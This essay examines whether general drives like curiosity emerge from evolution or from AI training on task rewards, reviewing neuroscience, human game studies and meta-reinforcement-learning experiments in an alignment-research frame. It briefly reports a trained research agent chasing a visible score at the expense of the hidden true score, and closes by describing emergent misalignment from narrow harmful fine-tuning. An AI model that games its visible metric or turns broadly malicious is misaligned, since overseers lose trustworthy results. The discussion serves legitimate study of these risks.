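Tooby and Cosmides argue convincingly against a creature with only one general drive, but their argument is much weaker against a general drive that works alongside specific ones such as hunger and fear. A liking for new places doesn't have to track fitness in every domain if a fear of heights and a disgust at rotten meat can override it.

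### The case for general motives

Barto cites rats that explore before they eat and monkeys that work at puzzles without getting food. Both behaviors suggest that animals have some such reward. In *Affective Neuroscience* (1998), Panksepp, a neuroscientist who studied emotion in mammals, proposed a brain system for it. SEEKING, as he called it, is one of the seven emotional systems the book describes. It depends heavily on dopamine, a chemical messenger that certain cells in the midbrain release. Electrical stimulation along the system's pathway makes a rat sniff and search its cage, and rats will press a lever repeatedly to get the stimulation.

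The system appears to serve more than one need. In the late 1960s, Valenstein and colleagues stimulated rats in the hypothalamus, a region this pathway runs through, and some of the rats ate in response. When they removed the food and kept stimulating the same spot, many of these rats began to drink or gnaw wood. If the current had only made them hungry, they should have looked for food.

However, a shared system need not have a goal of its own. Hunger, thirst and fear could all use the same machinery for searching, as a household robot uses the same wheels for every chore. Panksepp believed that the system also drives animals to explore when they have no particular need. Stimulation experiments can't establish this, because the experimenter switches the system on, so they don't show whether it would switch on without a need.

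Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka (2009) came closer to testing a general motive in *Midbrain Dopamine Neurons Signal Preference for Advance Information about Upcoming Rewards*. Two thirsty monkeys were equally likely to get a large or a small drink of water on each trial. Before the drink arrived, a monkey could choose between two targets. One led to a symbol that revealed the drink's size, and the other to a symbol that revealed nothing. The choice had no effect on the drink. Both monkeys came to prefer the informative target strongly, and dopamine cells that responded more to the promise of a large drink also responded more to the promise of information.

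This meets the harder half of the test for a general drive, because the information was useless and the monkeys had plenty of trials to learn that. A learned prediction of water doesn't easily explain the preference, since the symbol for a small drink should disappoint a monkey as much as the symbol for a large one pleases it. But if good news counts for more than bad news, the monkeys may have been choosing a chance of good news. The experiment also tested only one kind of information about one kind of reward, so it can't show that the monkeys wanted to know things in general.

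Chiappe and MacDonald defend a different kind of generality in *The Evolution of Domain-General Mechanisms in Intelligence and Learning* (2005). They argue that our ancestors often faced new problems, so evolution could not have produced a special mechanism for each. Working memory, reasoning by analogy and general learning abilities let people pursue evolved goals, such as getting resources, in unfamiliar conditions.

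### Where the two views are compatible

The general mechanisms that Chiappe and MacDonald describe are mostly ways of reaching goals, and the motives Kenrick and colleagues list are the goals themselves. Both views can be right, since a person can use very general intelligence to find a mate or protect a child. The generality here comes from working out how to reach a specific goal, so it is not evidence of a general drive.

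The two views conflict only over whether some of the ends are general too. In the discussion of Sotala's essay *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength*, one commenter places human drives on a spectrum. Breathing is at one end, where the drive and the behaviour are almost the same thing. Drives such as the desire for knowledge are at the other end, and they specify very little about what to do. Someone who wants knowledge may read books, launch rockets or do abstract mathematics, and evolution can't have selected for any of these directly. In the commenter's view, evolution strengthened the desire, and each person works out the methods by reasoning.

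Samuelson and Swinkels' argument allows for both specific and general drives. It implies that evolution would favour a specific reward or fear where the danger or benefit stayed the same for many generations and individuals could not learn about it in time. Evolution would favour a reward for the result where the best methods kept changing but individuals could work them out, and a desire for knowledge would be an extreme case of this. It is harder to establish whether evolution produced that desire as a separate reward, since people learn early in life that knowing things is useful.

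### Little Alchemy

*Empowerment contributes to exploration behaviour in a creative video game* (Brändle, Stocks and colleagues, 2023) examines how people explore in Little Alchemy 2, a computer game that offers no outside reward. A player starts with water, fire, earth and air and combines two elements at a time. Fire and earth make lava, for example, which the player can then use in further combinations. The game has 720 elements, and 3,452 of the 259,560 possible combinations produce something. The study analysed 29,493 players and about 4.7 million attempted combinations.

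They define empowerment more simply than Klyubin and colleagues did, as the number of different elements that an element can help to make. "Human" leads to 83 others and "alien" to only one. Players don't know these numbers in advance, so Brändle and colleagues approximated their intuitions with two neural networks. These learned from part of the game's combinations, with each element's name turned into numbers that reflect how Wikipedia uses the word, and then made predictions about the rest. One network estimated the probability that a combination works, and the other estimated which element it would produce. The empowerment value of combining $a$ and $b$ is then

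$$V(a,b)=P(\text{works}\mid a,b)\;\sum_e P(e\mid a,b)\,n_e$$

where $n_e$ is the number of elements that $e$ leads to. If life and clay have an 80% chance of making something, and it would certainly be a human, the value is $0.8\times83=66.4$. Life and space are worth only 1, even if they are certain to make an alien.

The rival model predicts that people choose elements they have rarely used. It gives each element the value

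$$U_e=\sqrt{\frac{\log T}{t_e+1}}$$

after $T$ attempts, $t_e$ of which used that element. Brändle and colleagues compared each combination a player chose with a random one that the player could have tried instead, and estimated how much weight each model needed to explain the choices. They also ran two smaller experiments in which they paid people for finding new elements. Tiny Alchemy was a simplified version of the game. Tiny Pixels had the same structure, but with scrambled pictures and nonsense names like "Flut" and "Snay".

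| Game | Players | Mean attempts | Mean elements | Weight on empowerment | Weight on rarely used elements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little Alchemy 2 | 29,493 | 158 | 51 | 0.38 | 0.22 |
| Tiny Alchemy | 97 | 466 | 89 | 0.30 | 0.09 |
| Tiny Pixels | 98 | 159 | 28 | −0.05 | 0.09 |

Players of the original game also tended to use a new element immediately if it led to many others, and were more likely to keep playing after making such elements. Success alone made them less likely to keep playing, perhaps because people like to stop after a success.

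The preference for empowerment is probably much weaker than the table suggests. A combination that fails can't lead to anything, so a player who only wanted combinations to work would also appear to seek empowerment. Brändle and colleagues therefore compared successful choices only with successful alternatives, and failures only with failures. The weight on empowerment, this time calculated from the game's true structure, was only 0.08. Another way of separating empowerment from success gave 0.12. The tendency to reuse recent elements was far stronger, with a weight of 1.76, though the game encourages this by leaving unsuccessful elements in the play area.

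The results for Tiny Pixels suggest that people need to understand a world before they can seek options in it. A player who can't tell what "Flut" might make can't guess how many things it leads to. Knowledge may also matter when researchers compare age groups. *Uncertainty-driven little alchemists*, which compares children and adults in Little Alchemy, notes that children are more likely than adults to seek uncertainty, but also bring different experience and assumptions to a task.

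These results don't establish a general drive, because options were useful in the game. A player who only wanted to make many elements could work out that a human is a better choice than an alien. A better test would be to tell players that they have one attempt left. Players who valued options only as a way to make more elements would then have no reason to prefer the element that leads to 83 others, but players who wanted options for their own sake would still prefer it. Even that preference could have been learned rather than evolved, since every adult has had years to learn that options are worth having.

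### The parallel with machine training

Writers on AI risk often treat evolution as a precedent for machine training. They point out that evolution selected for reproduction but produced people who use contraception. One could similarly argue that evolution selected our ancestors for success at many specific tasks and produced curious people, so a network trained on many tasks should become curious too.

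Pope (2022), in *Evolution is a bad analogy for AGI*, raises an objection to the first argument that also undermines the second. Evolution selects genomes. A genome specifies a learning process and a reward system, and a person's values form as that process runs through a particular life. Once we know the learning process, the reward system and the surroundings, we can learn nothing more about that person's values from evolution. Gradient descent, which trains a neural network by many small adjustments, directly changes the network that chooses the actions. Pope therefore thinks that training an AI resembles a person's learning much more than it resembles evolution. When predicting what an AI will value, Pope initially gave human learning about 60% of the weight and evolution about 4%, and later shifted a good deal of weight to results from machine learning.

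Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, estimates that a brain updating itself twice a second makes about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation, during which evolution takes a single step. Pope also argues that modern people each learned from scratch in the modern world, so they and ancestral people are separate training runs with similar reward systems, rather than one trained system moved to a new environment.

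If a general drive such as curiosity is part of the human reward system, natural selection put it there over many lifetimes. A robot trained on a hundred chores with a fixed reward function has no second process, like evolution, that could add a reward for opening cupboards. Gradient descent could still give the robot a habit of opening them, or a goal that involves opening them, but curiosity built into the human reward system would not be evidence that it does. The nearest machine counterpart to evolution is a computer search for reward functions.

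Pope's account of why we don't want fitness itself is less convincing. Pope argues that no ancestor had the concept of genetic fitness, so people did not vary in how much they valued it and evolution could not select for valuing it. But our ancestors knew what grandchildren were, and wanting as many as possible would have been a good substitute. Samuelson and Swinkels argue more convincingly that this desire would not have been enough, because people could not work out which foods, risks and partners lead to grandchildren.

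*Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* objects that we would have to throw out most arguments from precedent if we ignored every precedent whose mechanism we understand and don't expect to recur. This is reasonable if we only want an existence proof, because evolution does show that selecting for one thing can produce creatures that want other things. But to predict which other things a learner will want, we need to understand the mechanism.

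The best reply accepts Pope's objection and replaces evolution with a designer. Byrnes (2025), in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, imagines a designer called Ev who builds humans 100,000 years ago, hoping they will have high genetic fitness. Ev gives them a powerful learning algorithm and a set of innate rewards and penalties, including pain for injuries, pleasure in sweet food, and an interest in novelty so that they explore their surroundings. Ev tests the design in Africa, where it works, and leaves. Ev returns today to find people drinking Coca-Cola and "exploring" video games indoors. Ev corresponds to a programmer who writes a reward function, and humans correspond to the learner that trains on it, so Pope's point about two levels no longer applies. Humans also caused most of the change themselves, by inventing things that Ev never considered.

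It is not obvious that Ev should be disappointed. Cannell argues in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* that human intelligence was an enormous success by evolution's measure. Byrnes replies that Ev would be surprised either way, and that an AI's designers might be too.

Byrnes's story is good evidence that a general reward can keep operating in settings where it no longer serves its original purpose. But Ev wrote the novelty reward, so the story can't show that a learner with only narrow rewards would develop a general one.

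Pope's objection is also weaker for training methods that have two levels of learning. Pope discusses one in which the inner level used 10 to 40 times as much computation as the outer, and notes that later researchers got about the same performance after removing almost all of the inner level. Developers therefore have little reason to copy evolution's extreme imbalance between the two levels. But a network with memory can learn within a task while gradient descent adjusts its parameters across tasks, so task rewards alone could shape how it explores.

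## Learning to explore from task rewards alone

Meta-reinforcement learning trains a policy with memory on many tasks so that it learns to adapt to a new one. Gradient descent changes the network slowly across tasks, while the network's memory lets it learn quickly within each task. For example, a robot might learn to fetch plates in kitchens that keep them in different places. The trainer picks a kitchen at random and keeps it fixed for a block of several episodes. Each episode starts over, but the robot remembers the earlier ones. It earns reward only for fetching a plate. When the block ends, the trainer usually clears the robot's memory and picks another kitchen. Over thousands of blocks, gradient descent strengthens whatever led to a high total reward per block. Unlike the hand-built curiosity formulas, this training gives no bonus for novelty.

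Exploring early can still earn more reward overall. Suppose each episode is one day, and every kitchen has a distant pantry that always holds plates. Fetching plates from the pantry earns the robot 0.5, because the trip is slow. A cupboard beside the sink holds plates in one kitchen out of four. The robot earns 1 if it finds plates there and nothing that day if it doesn't. Checking the cupboard on the first day therefore earns 0.25 on average, half as much as going to the pantry. But if the plates are there, the robot can earn 1 instead of 0.5 on every later day.

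| Days in the same kitchen | Always use the pantry | Look in the cupboard on the first day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.875 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 2.125 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 5.875 |

With blocks of four days or more, training favours a robot that looks once in the cupboard of each new kitchen. For this to happen, the robot must remember what it saw, and training must give the first day's look credit for the later days' plates. If either is missing, the pantry is always the better choice.

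### Taking the conditions away

In *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, Rentschler and Roberts (2025) tested repetition, memory and long-term credit by removing them one at a time. Their simplest task was a three-armed bandit, a choice between three arms that each pay out with a fixed, unknown probability. After each episode there was a $1/n$ chance that a new block would begin with new probabilities, so blocks lasted $n$ episodes on average. For the agent, they fine-tuned a language model, Llama 3.2 3B, to estimate each action's value from a record of recent actions and rewards. The training data came from random choices.

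They compared it with two standard methods. One usually picks the arm that has done best so far but sometimes tries a random one. The other, Thompson sampling, draws a plausible payout for each arm from its current probability estimates and picks the arm with the highest draw. Random choice scores 0, and an agent that knew the best arm would score 1.

| Mean episodes per block | Best arm so far, sometimes random | Thompson sampling | Trained agent |
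|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.499 | 0.614 | 0.704 |
| 10 | 0.354 | 0.339 | 0.509 |
| 3 | 0.147 | 0.092 | 0.325 |
| 1 | −0.083 | −0.066 | 0.043 |

Cutting the agent's memory had a similar effect. With blocks of 30 episodes, the agent scored 0.704 with a memory of 1,024 tokens (the units of text a language model reads), 0.792 with 256 and 0.547 with 64. With 32 tokens it scored −0.052, no better than chance.

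Rentschler and Roberts conclude that exploration disappears without repetition or memory. The scores can't quite show this, because they measure reward rather than exploration. When every block lasts one episode, nothing an agent learns about the arms is useful later, so even an agent that always explored would score about 0. Thompson sampling, which is designed to explore, scored about 0. The results do confirm that exploring no longer increases reward under these conditions, which would lead training to remove it.

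Their second task, Frozen Lake, shows the agent's behavior more directly. The agent crosses a small grid with holes and receives a reward of $1/t$ for reaching the goal in $t$ steps. Rentschler and Roberts recorded where the agent went over ten trials in one grid. In the first three episodes of a block, it spent about 9% of its time steps in holes and almost none at the goal. From the eighth episode on, it spent 0.2% in holes and 2.1% at the goal. It sometimes wasted many steps walking into walls, and in some trials it never found the goal. In others, it found the goal early by chance and then stopped exploring, which suggests it had been exploring to find the goal.

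Removing long-term credit meant that training counted only the reward in the current episode. The agent still did about as well on the bandit task as before, which was surprising because the benefit of trying an unfamiliar arm comes in later episodes.

Rentschler and Roberts suggest that the agent was accidentally doing something close to Thompson sampling. A transformer's estimate of an arm's value depends on everything in its memory, including irrelevant details of earlier choices. The estimates may therefore vary like draws from a range of plausible payouts, and the agent picks the arm with the highest estimate. As evidence, they gave the agent the same bandit with different random histories in its memory. Its first choices varied widely between histories but became more consistent as it gathered experience. They acknowledge that they have no theoretical explanation for this.

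A simpler possibility is that the agent is greedy, meaning that it cares only about the next reward. If every payout probability from 0 to 1 is equally likely, an untried arm has an expected payout of 1/2, and an arm that failed on its only try has an expected payout of 1/3. A greedy agent would therefore switch from the failed arm to an untried one without placing any value on information. The experiment doesn't rule this out, because none of the methods it compared was a greedy agent.

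Under either explanation, the agent tries different arms without seeking information. This works less well when getting information takes several steps. In Frozen Lake, removing long-term credit lowered the score from 0.670 to 0.408.

Nishimori, Parmas and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence of Exploration in Policy Gradient Reinforcement Learning via Retrying*, build repetition into the objective itself, by scoring a policy on the best of several tries. In one of their examples, one of two arms pays 1 and the other pays nothing, and the second arm is the good one three times in four. With a single try, an agent should always choose the second arm. With two independent tries, an agent that chooses the second arm with probability $p$ gets the reward with probability

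$$\tfrac34\left[1-(1-p)^2\right]+\tfrac14\left[1-p^2\right]$$

This gain is largest at $p=3/4$, where the agent succeeds 81% of the time instead of 75%. But if the agent knows which arm gives the reward, its best policy is to choose that arm every time, however many tries it has. It then has no reason to explore, whereas a general drive to explore would persist even without uncertainty.

### When training removes exploration

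Even with a good memory and repeated episodes, exploring may cost more than it earns. Lange and Sprekeler (2020), in *Learning Not to Learn*, worked out where the line falls in a two-armed bandit. One arm always pays 0. The other has an average payout $\mu$ that stays fixed for the agent's lifetime of $T$ pulls and varies between lifetimes around a mean of −1, with a standard deviation of $\sigma_p$. Each pull also adds random noise. If the agent tries the risky arm $n$ times and then commits to one arm, its expected total reward is

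$$-n+(T-n)\;\mathbb E\left[\mu\; p(\hat\mu>0)\right]$$

where $\hat\mu$ is its estimate of $\mu$ after the $n$ trials. The first term is the cost of trying the arm, and the second is what the agent earns from keeping it if the estimate is positive.

Without noise, one pull reveals $\mu$ exactly. If $\sigma_p=1$, knowing $\mu$ adds an average of only 0.083 to the reward from each remaining pull, so trying the risky arm increases expected total reward only if the agent's lifetime is at least 14 pulls. If $\sigma_p=0.5$, the risky arm is rarely the better one, and the lifetime has to be at least 237 pulls. Noise raises both minimum lifetimes. An agent with a lifetime of 100 pulls may therefore do best never to try the risky arm, even though it is sometimes better.

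Lange and Sprekeler trained recurrent networks on such bandits and found the two kinds of behaviour that the mathematics predicts. In some conditions the networks explored and then chose, and in others they always took the safe arm. Near the boundary between these conditions, the outcome depended on chance. Lange and Sprekeler trained 1,000 networks with different starting weights on the same tasks, in a condition near the boundary where exploring was slightly better. Some learned to explore, and others never tried the risky arm. A set of tasks therefore doesn't always determine whether a learner will explore.

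A similar pattern appeared in a grid with three rewards. The smallest was always in the same nearby square, while the larger ones were farther away and moved between lifetimes. Networks trained on short lifetimes walked to the small reward every time. With longer lifetimes, they learned to search for the medium reward, and then for the large one.

Exploration may also fail to develop where it would increase total reward. Early in training, the household robot hasn't yet learned to go back to the cupboard where it found plates, so looking in the cupboard lowers its reward by 0.25 and leads to no later gain. Training therefore makes the robot look less often. If it stops looking, it never gets the practice it needs to learn to use what it finds.

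Norman and Clune (2023), in *First-Explore, then Exploit*, show that a learner trained on task reward alone can fail to learn to explore when exploring means giving up reward. In their first task, one arm of a bandit always gives a reward of 0.5, while the others average 0 but usually include a better one. They trained RL², a standard meta-reinforcement learning method, to maximise its total reward over 100 pulls. In four of five training runs, it learned to pull only the guaranteed arm, for a total of exactly 50. When they lowered the guaranteed reward to 0, so that exploring no longer meant giving up reward, the same method explored and did well.

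In the second task, an agent moves blindly through a grid where two thirds of the hidden rewards are negative. In the third, the agent navigates a maze and can see where the rewards are, but not whether each location holds a treasure or a trap. Agents trained with two of the three standard methods learned to spin on the spot in the maze, so they earned exactly 0 in every run.

Norman and Clune train two policies. The first is trained to earn as much reward as possible in its own episode. The second gets credit only when its episode helps the first policy do better in the next one, so low early rewards don't train it to stop exploring. After training, Norman and Clune test how many episodes of exploring give the highest total reward and keep that number fixed.

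| Task | Random actions | Best standard meta-RL method | First-Explore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit with a guaranteed arm | 5.2 | 56.1 | 127.7 |
| Hidden rewards in a grid | −5.5 | 0.2 | 2.0 |
| Maze with treasures and traps | −0.23 | 0.07 | 0.47 |

Norman and Clune's agent still learns only from task rewards, but they decided in advance that part of it would only explore. That part also ignores penalties. They warn that a robot chef trained this way might try dangerous mistakes in a real kitchen, even if its reward function penalized them. Because the number of exploring episodes is fixed, the combined agent would keep exploring even if it found the best option immediately. This persistence looks like a drive, but it comes from a schedule that the designers imposed.

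Task rewards alone did not produce the exploration in these experiments. They determined which exploration survived, but the first attempts had to come from another source. Rentschler and Roberts trained on random actions, and Norman and Clune began with randomly initialised policies. Lange and Sprekeler gave their networks a bonus for acting unpredictably, which they considered important and reduced during training.

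### Larger worlds and language models

DeepMind had already shown that the method can work on a very large scale. In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, its Adaptive Agents Team (2023) trained an agent called AdA in a simulated 3D world with more than 10⁴⁰ possible tasks. The agent earns reward only while a task's goal is satisfied. Many tasks also have rules about what happens when objects meet. For example, a yellow sphere and a black cube might turn into a purple cube when they come close together. Some or all of these rules can be hidden, so the agent has to experiment. It gets up to six attempts at a task during training and remembers the earlier ones.

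On hand-written tasks kept out of training, AdA tried combinations of objects, found a solution and then refined it, about as quickly as trained human players. Its training favoured tasks it could learn from. One filter compared its score with that of a policy that did nothing, which probably removed many tasks where trying things out was pointless. Norman and Clune add that AdA always maximised its reward in the current attempt. It may therefore never have learned to give up reward in one attempt to learn something for the next.

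In *Training a Generally Curious Agent*, Tajwar, Jiang and colleagues (2025) applied a related idea to a language model, Llama 3.1 8B, using a method they call PAPRIKA. They wrote ten groups of text tasks in which the model has to find something out within a limited number of turns. The groups include twenty questions, Wordle, Battleship, a murder mystery and a customer-service problem. The model usually made 20 attempts at each training task. Tajwar and colleagues paired the attempt that succeeded in the fewest turns with a worse one, and trained the model to make the better one more likely. Training on about 22,500 attempts raised the model's average success rate by 47% relative to its original rate.

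To test transfer, the researchers trained the model on nine task groups and tested it on the tenth. On a bandit task, where the model had to identify the best arm, success rose from 42.25% to 62.25% even though the model had seen no bandits in training. Performance on Mastermind, a code-breaking game, hardly improved. In several groups, including the bandits, an answer in the wrong format counted as a failure, so some of the gain may reflect better rule-following rather than better exploration. Every group also involved hidden information worth finding.

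Tajwar and colleagues say that their model should gather only the information it needs for the task. Their training encourages this, because an attempt with unnecessary questions takes more turns and is less likely to be preferred. Despite the paper's title, they don't claim to have produced curiosity in the usual sense.

Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) come closer to the plates example in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, because they give early attempts credit for success in later ones. Their agent has three attempts at a task and writes itself a note after each failure. They compared it with agents trained on single attempts, using the same total number of training attempts. The percentages below show how often each agent succeeded on its first attempt and within three attempts.

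| Task | Best single-attempt training: first | By third | Training across attempts: first | By third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minesweeper | 52.0 | 55.1 | 44.1 | 74.4 |
| Webshop (online shopping) | 73.4 | 75.2 | 67.8 | 89.1 |
| Sokoban (pushing boxes) | 41.6 | 44.1 | 42.4 | 55.9 |

In Minesweeper and Webshop, the agent did worse on its first attempt and much better by its third, as one would expect if it had learned to give up some early success for information. The best setting for Minesweeper also gave later attempts more weight than the best setting for the other two tasks. In Sokoban, however, the whole board is visible, so the gain must come from something other than uncovering information, such as trying a different plan after a failure. This could also explain part of the gain in the other tasks.

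The skill transferred to unfamiliar chores in ALFWorld, the text-based household. Jiang and colleagues trained on four kinds of chore and tested on two others. Success on chores that involved cooling an object rose from 58.1% with single-attempt training to 81.0%, and success on chores that involved moving two objects rose from 36.0% to 50.2%.

### When there is nothing worth finding

AdA, PAPRIKA and the ALFWorld agents all explore on tasks outside their training, at least when those tasks are similar to the ones they trained on. They therefore partly meet the first half of the criterion for a general drive. The second half requires that the learner keep exploring when the information is worthless and it can tell that it is.

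Lange and Sprekeler's bandit experiment is a weak test of whether networks acquire a general drive to explore. They counted how often their networks tried the risky arm on test bandits where it was always the worse choice, but a network could find this out only by trying the arm. The grid experiment comes closer to a fair test, because a network that had already found the large reward could tell when too little time remained to reach it again. The networks then went to the small reward nearby, which looks much more like instrumental calculation than a fixed attraction to distant squares.

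In a cleaner test, the experimenter would put a sign in every kitchen showing the number of days left, and train the robot until it used the sign. The experimenter would then move the robot to a garage full of closed drawers, with a sign showing one day left, and ask for a tool whose location the robot already knows. A robot that explores only when it calculates that exploring will increase its reward would fetch the tool and leave the drawers shut, but one with a general drive for information would still open some of them. None of these meta-reinforcement learning experiments included a condition like this.

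Language models with a search engine provide less clear evidence. *SAAS* (2026) reports how often such models search on questions they can answer without searching. Two trained systems searched on 99.9% and 100% of those questions, while a system whose reward penalised unnecessary searches did so on 45.9%. If searches aren't penalised, though, searching every time is a sensible policy, and a model may be unable to identify which questions it can answer unaided. The systems also differed in how they were trained, so the comparison can't show that rewards for correct answers caused the constant searching.

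*Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) finds that searching generally improves accuracy on answerable questions but makes models worse at declining to answer unanswerable ones. The problem is worse in models that reason at length. Again, a model that doesn't realise a question is unanswerable has a good reason to search. *Learning to Explore* (2026) describes agents whose exploration increased early in training and then levelled off, and interprets this as learning to explore only when necessary. Those agents were explicitly rewarded for useful exploration, so they are not evidence about task rewards alone.

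The most suggestive cases come from Samanta, Efroni and colleagues (2026), in *Learning What to Investigate Next*. They trained a language model to direct research by choosing each investigation, which a second model then carried out. The first model earned a reward whenever the best result so far improved, as measured by a score visible during the work. They judged the final result by a separate, hidden score. They compared the trained system with an untrained one in 100 matched pairs of runs in each of four research settings, and had a language model classify what each system did.

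In one setting, the systems had to work out which variables cause which by intervening on them. The research policy had never trained on this setting, although an earlier stage of training, on forecasting progress, had included it. The trained system tested a specific uncertain link in 55% of its runs, compared with 34% for the untrained one. Across all four settings, it kept trying minor variants that taught it little in 75 of 400 runs, compared with 134 for the untrained system. This greater selectiveness again fits calculation better than a general appetite for information.

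But in one physics task, the trained system discovered the correct force law early and then used its remaining experiments to collect more varied data. Six further rounds raised its visible score by 0.006. Its final hidden score was 0.00085, compared with 1.000 for the untrained system, which had tested the law directly.

A drive for information would look much like this, but the system may instead have been pursuing the reward it trained on. In its instructions to the second model, it asked for the new data in order to improve a measure that was part of the visible score. Samanta and colleagues chose the case as an illustration and say it can't establish the cause.

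They describe another case, from the setting with causes and interventions, as consistent with the trained system having learned elsewhere to prefer new evidence. The untrained system asked for the one missing link in its diagram and finished with a perfect score. The trained system kept running broad searches and finished with 0.844. But its diagram still contained seven errors, so it had good reason to keep looking.

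## When one general solution is shorter than many narrow ones

In the meta-reinforcement learning experiments, training favoured exploration when exploration raised the total reward. Compression could favour a general solution even if many narrow rules earned the same total reward.

### Counting the bits

The minimum description length principle makes this argument exact. Moskovitz, Kao and colleagues (2022), in *Minimum Description Length Control*, state it as choosing the hypothesis $H$ that minimises

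$$L(H)+L(D\mid H)$$

The first term is the number of bits needed to write down the hypothesis. The second is the number needed to write down the data $D$ given the hypothesis, including any exceptions to it. For the household robot, the data are the right actions in every chore. According to *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning* (2024), minimising the first term alone gives an over-general model that fits the data badly. For example, the rule "always open the nearest cupboard" is very short but would need a very long list of exceptions.

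Suppose the robot has $N$ chores. Separate rules cost $h$ bits each, or $Nh$ in total. A shared solution stores a planner of $p$ bits and a drive of $d$ bits once, plus $s$ bits per chore to specify the goal. It is shorter when

$$p+d+Ns<Nh,\qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad N>\frac{p+d}{h-s}$$

With $h=200$, $s=20$, $p=5{,}000$ and $d=400$, the break-even point is 30 chores. These numbers are only illustrative, since nobody has measured them for a real learner. At 100 chores, the separate rules take 20,000 bits and the shared solution takes 7,400.

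But nearly all of this saving comes from the planner. If the planner makes no mistakes, deleting the drive saves another 400 bits and changes nothing the robot does at work. The drive is worth storing only if it corrects the planner's mistakes. Suppose the planner looks just a few steps ahead, so it often fails to search and needs 10 bits of exceptions per chore. If the drive makes those exceptions unnecessary, over 40 chores it saves the 400 bits needed to store it.

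| Chores | Separate rules | Perfect planner, no drive | Limited planner, no drive | Planner with drive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,000 | 5,200 | 5,300 | 5,600 |
| 30 | 6,000 | 5,600 | 5,900 | 6,000 |
| 40 | 8,000 | 5,800 | 6,200 | 6,200 |
| 100 | 20,000 | 7,000 | 8,000 | 7,400 |

The drive can also cause mistakes. If the pan is often in plain view and the drive still makes the robot search the cupboards, each such case needs an exception, and the exceptions could add more length than the drive saves. Mistakes in situations that training never included need no exceptions, so a solution with a drive that does harm only in those situations can still be the shorter one.

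This count is hard to apply to a neural network. *Learning Options via Compression* (2022) describes computing a network's true description length as "a tall order", although it cites evidence that deep learning tends towards simple solutions without any explicit pressure. The count also excludes computation time, so a drive that adds bits might still help a planner by saving it from working out the same thing repeatedly.

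### A shared policy for many tasks

Some algorithms compress behaviour across tasks on purpose, so researchers can look at what the shared part contains. Teh, Bapst and colleagues (2017), in *Distral*, train one policy $\pi_i$ for each task and a shared policy $\pi_0$ that captures what the task policies have in common. They maximise

$$\sum_i \mathbb E_{\pi_i}\left[\sum_t\gamma^t\left(R_i-c_{\text{KL}}\log\frac{\pi_i(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_0(a_t\mid s_t)}-c_{\text{Ent}}\log\pi_i(a_t\mid s_t)\right)\right]$$

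The first term is the reward for task $i$. The second penalises a task policy for departing from the shared one, and the third encourages varied actions so that the policies keep exploring. The constants $c_{\text{KL}}$ and $c_{\text{Ent}}$ set the strength of the last two terms. Suppose the shared policy turns left in a hallway 90% of the time. A task policy that always turns left has a penalty of $\log_2(1/0.9)\approx0.15$ bits there, while one that always turns right has a penalty of 3.3 bits. A task policy will therefore turn right only if the reward for doing so is large enough.

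In the simplest version, training alternates between two steps. The first improves each task policy while the shared policy stays fixed. The second keeps the task policies fixed and fits the shared policy to their combined behaviour, so that it becomes an average of what they do in each state. This average then guides the next round of task training.

Teh and colleagues first tried this in two rooms joined by a corridor, with the goal in a different random place for each task. The shared policy took the agent's position, last action and last reward as input. In the corridor, it learned to keep going in the same direction. Agents trained this way learned much faster than agents that learned each task separately.

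An agent's current direction carries some information about its goal. If it is already moving left along the corridor, its goal is probably in the left-hand room. The shared policy of keeping the same direction can therefore help the agent reach its goal without representing that goal, and the policy doesn't favor either room.

Distral's benefits depended on how similar the tasks were, and having many rewards does not guarantee that tasks have much in common. In eight 3D mazes, Distral learned faster and finished with better scores than the standard methods. In eight games of laser tag, which differed much more in their maps and required behaviour, it was not significantly better than separate training, the best of the standard methods.

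### Making the shared part simple

Distral compresses the task policies but puts no price on a complicated shared policy. Minimum description length control adds that price. Moskovitz, Miller and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Theory of Dual-Process Control*, write the objective as

$$\mathbb E_\pi[R]-\lambda\left[L(\pi_0)+L(\pi\mid\pi_0)\right]$$

Here $\pi$ is a control policy that chooses the actions, $\pi_0$ is a simpler default policy, and $\lambda$ sets how much simplicity matters relative to reward. The two description lengths are the information needed to store the default policy and the information needed to record where the control policy departs from it.

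When tasks arrive one at a time, the algorithm trains the control policy on each new task, penalising it for departing from the default. It adds the control policy's choices to a record of solutions to earlier tasks, then retrains the default to predict the whole record as simply as possible. It measures simplicity by adding random noise to the default network's weights, and favours settings that tolerate a lot of it. A weight that can vary widely without changing the predictions carries little information, so the network can do without it.

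Moskovitz and colleagues tested the method in a grid of four rooms. The goal could be anywhere in two of the rooms for the first 20,000 episodes, then moved to the other two. The default policy received the agent's position, a view of the neighbouring squares, the last action, the last reward and the location of the goal. The policy learned to ignore the goal and the last reward, and typically headed for the nearest door. When the goals moved, the agent adapted faster than one whose default policy was trained without pressure to be simple.

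The default policy's tendency to head for doors is the most like a general drive of all the results from these algorithms. Doors help with many goals, and the policy headed for them without using the current goal. But its input identified the exact square the agent was on, so it could have memorised a direction for each square in one building. A better test would put the default policy alone in a new building and see whether it still went to the doors. In the complete agent, the control policy could also override the default whenever the goal required a different move.

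With fewer goals, compression left the default with a preference for one location and no sign of a broader interest in rooms or options. Moskovitz, Miller and colleagues trained an agent on two goal locations, one of which came up more often. When they removed the control network, the agent ignored the cue that marked the current goal and always went to the more frequent location. They compare this with people with frontal brain damage who drift towards familiar destinations.

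The penalty on complexity keeps the default policy from storing too much about one task, which can make another task harder to learn. In an experiment with a simulated cart and pole, the default policy without this penalty tended to copy the agent's behavior on the latest task. When that task was to keep the pole balanced, the agent never learned the next one, which was to swing the pole up from below.

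### When nobody asks for compression

Distral and minimum description length control both reward sharing explicitly. The best evidence that ordinary training can lead to a general solution rather than a narrow one without such a reward comes from language models. Fine-tuning (further training) an existing model on harmful examples from a single field, such as bad medical advice, often makes it give harmful or malicious answers to unrelated questions too. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

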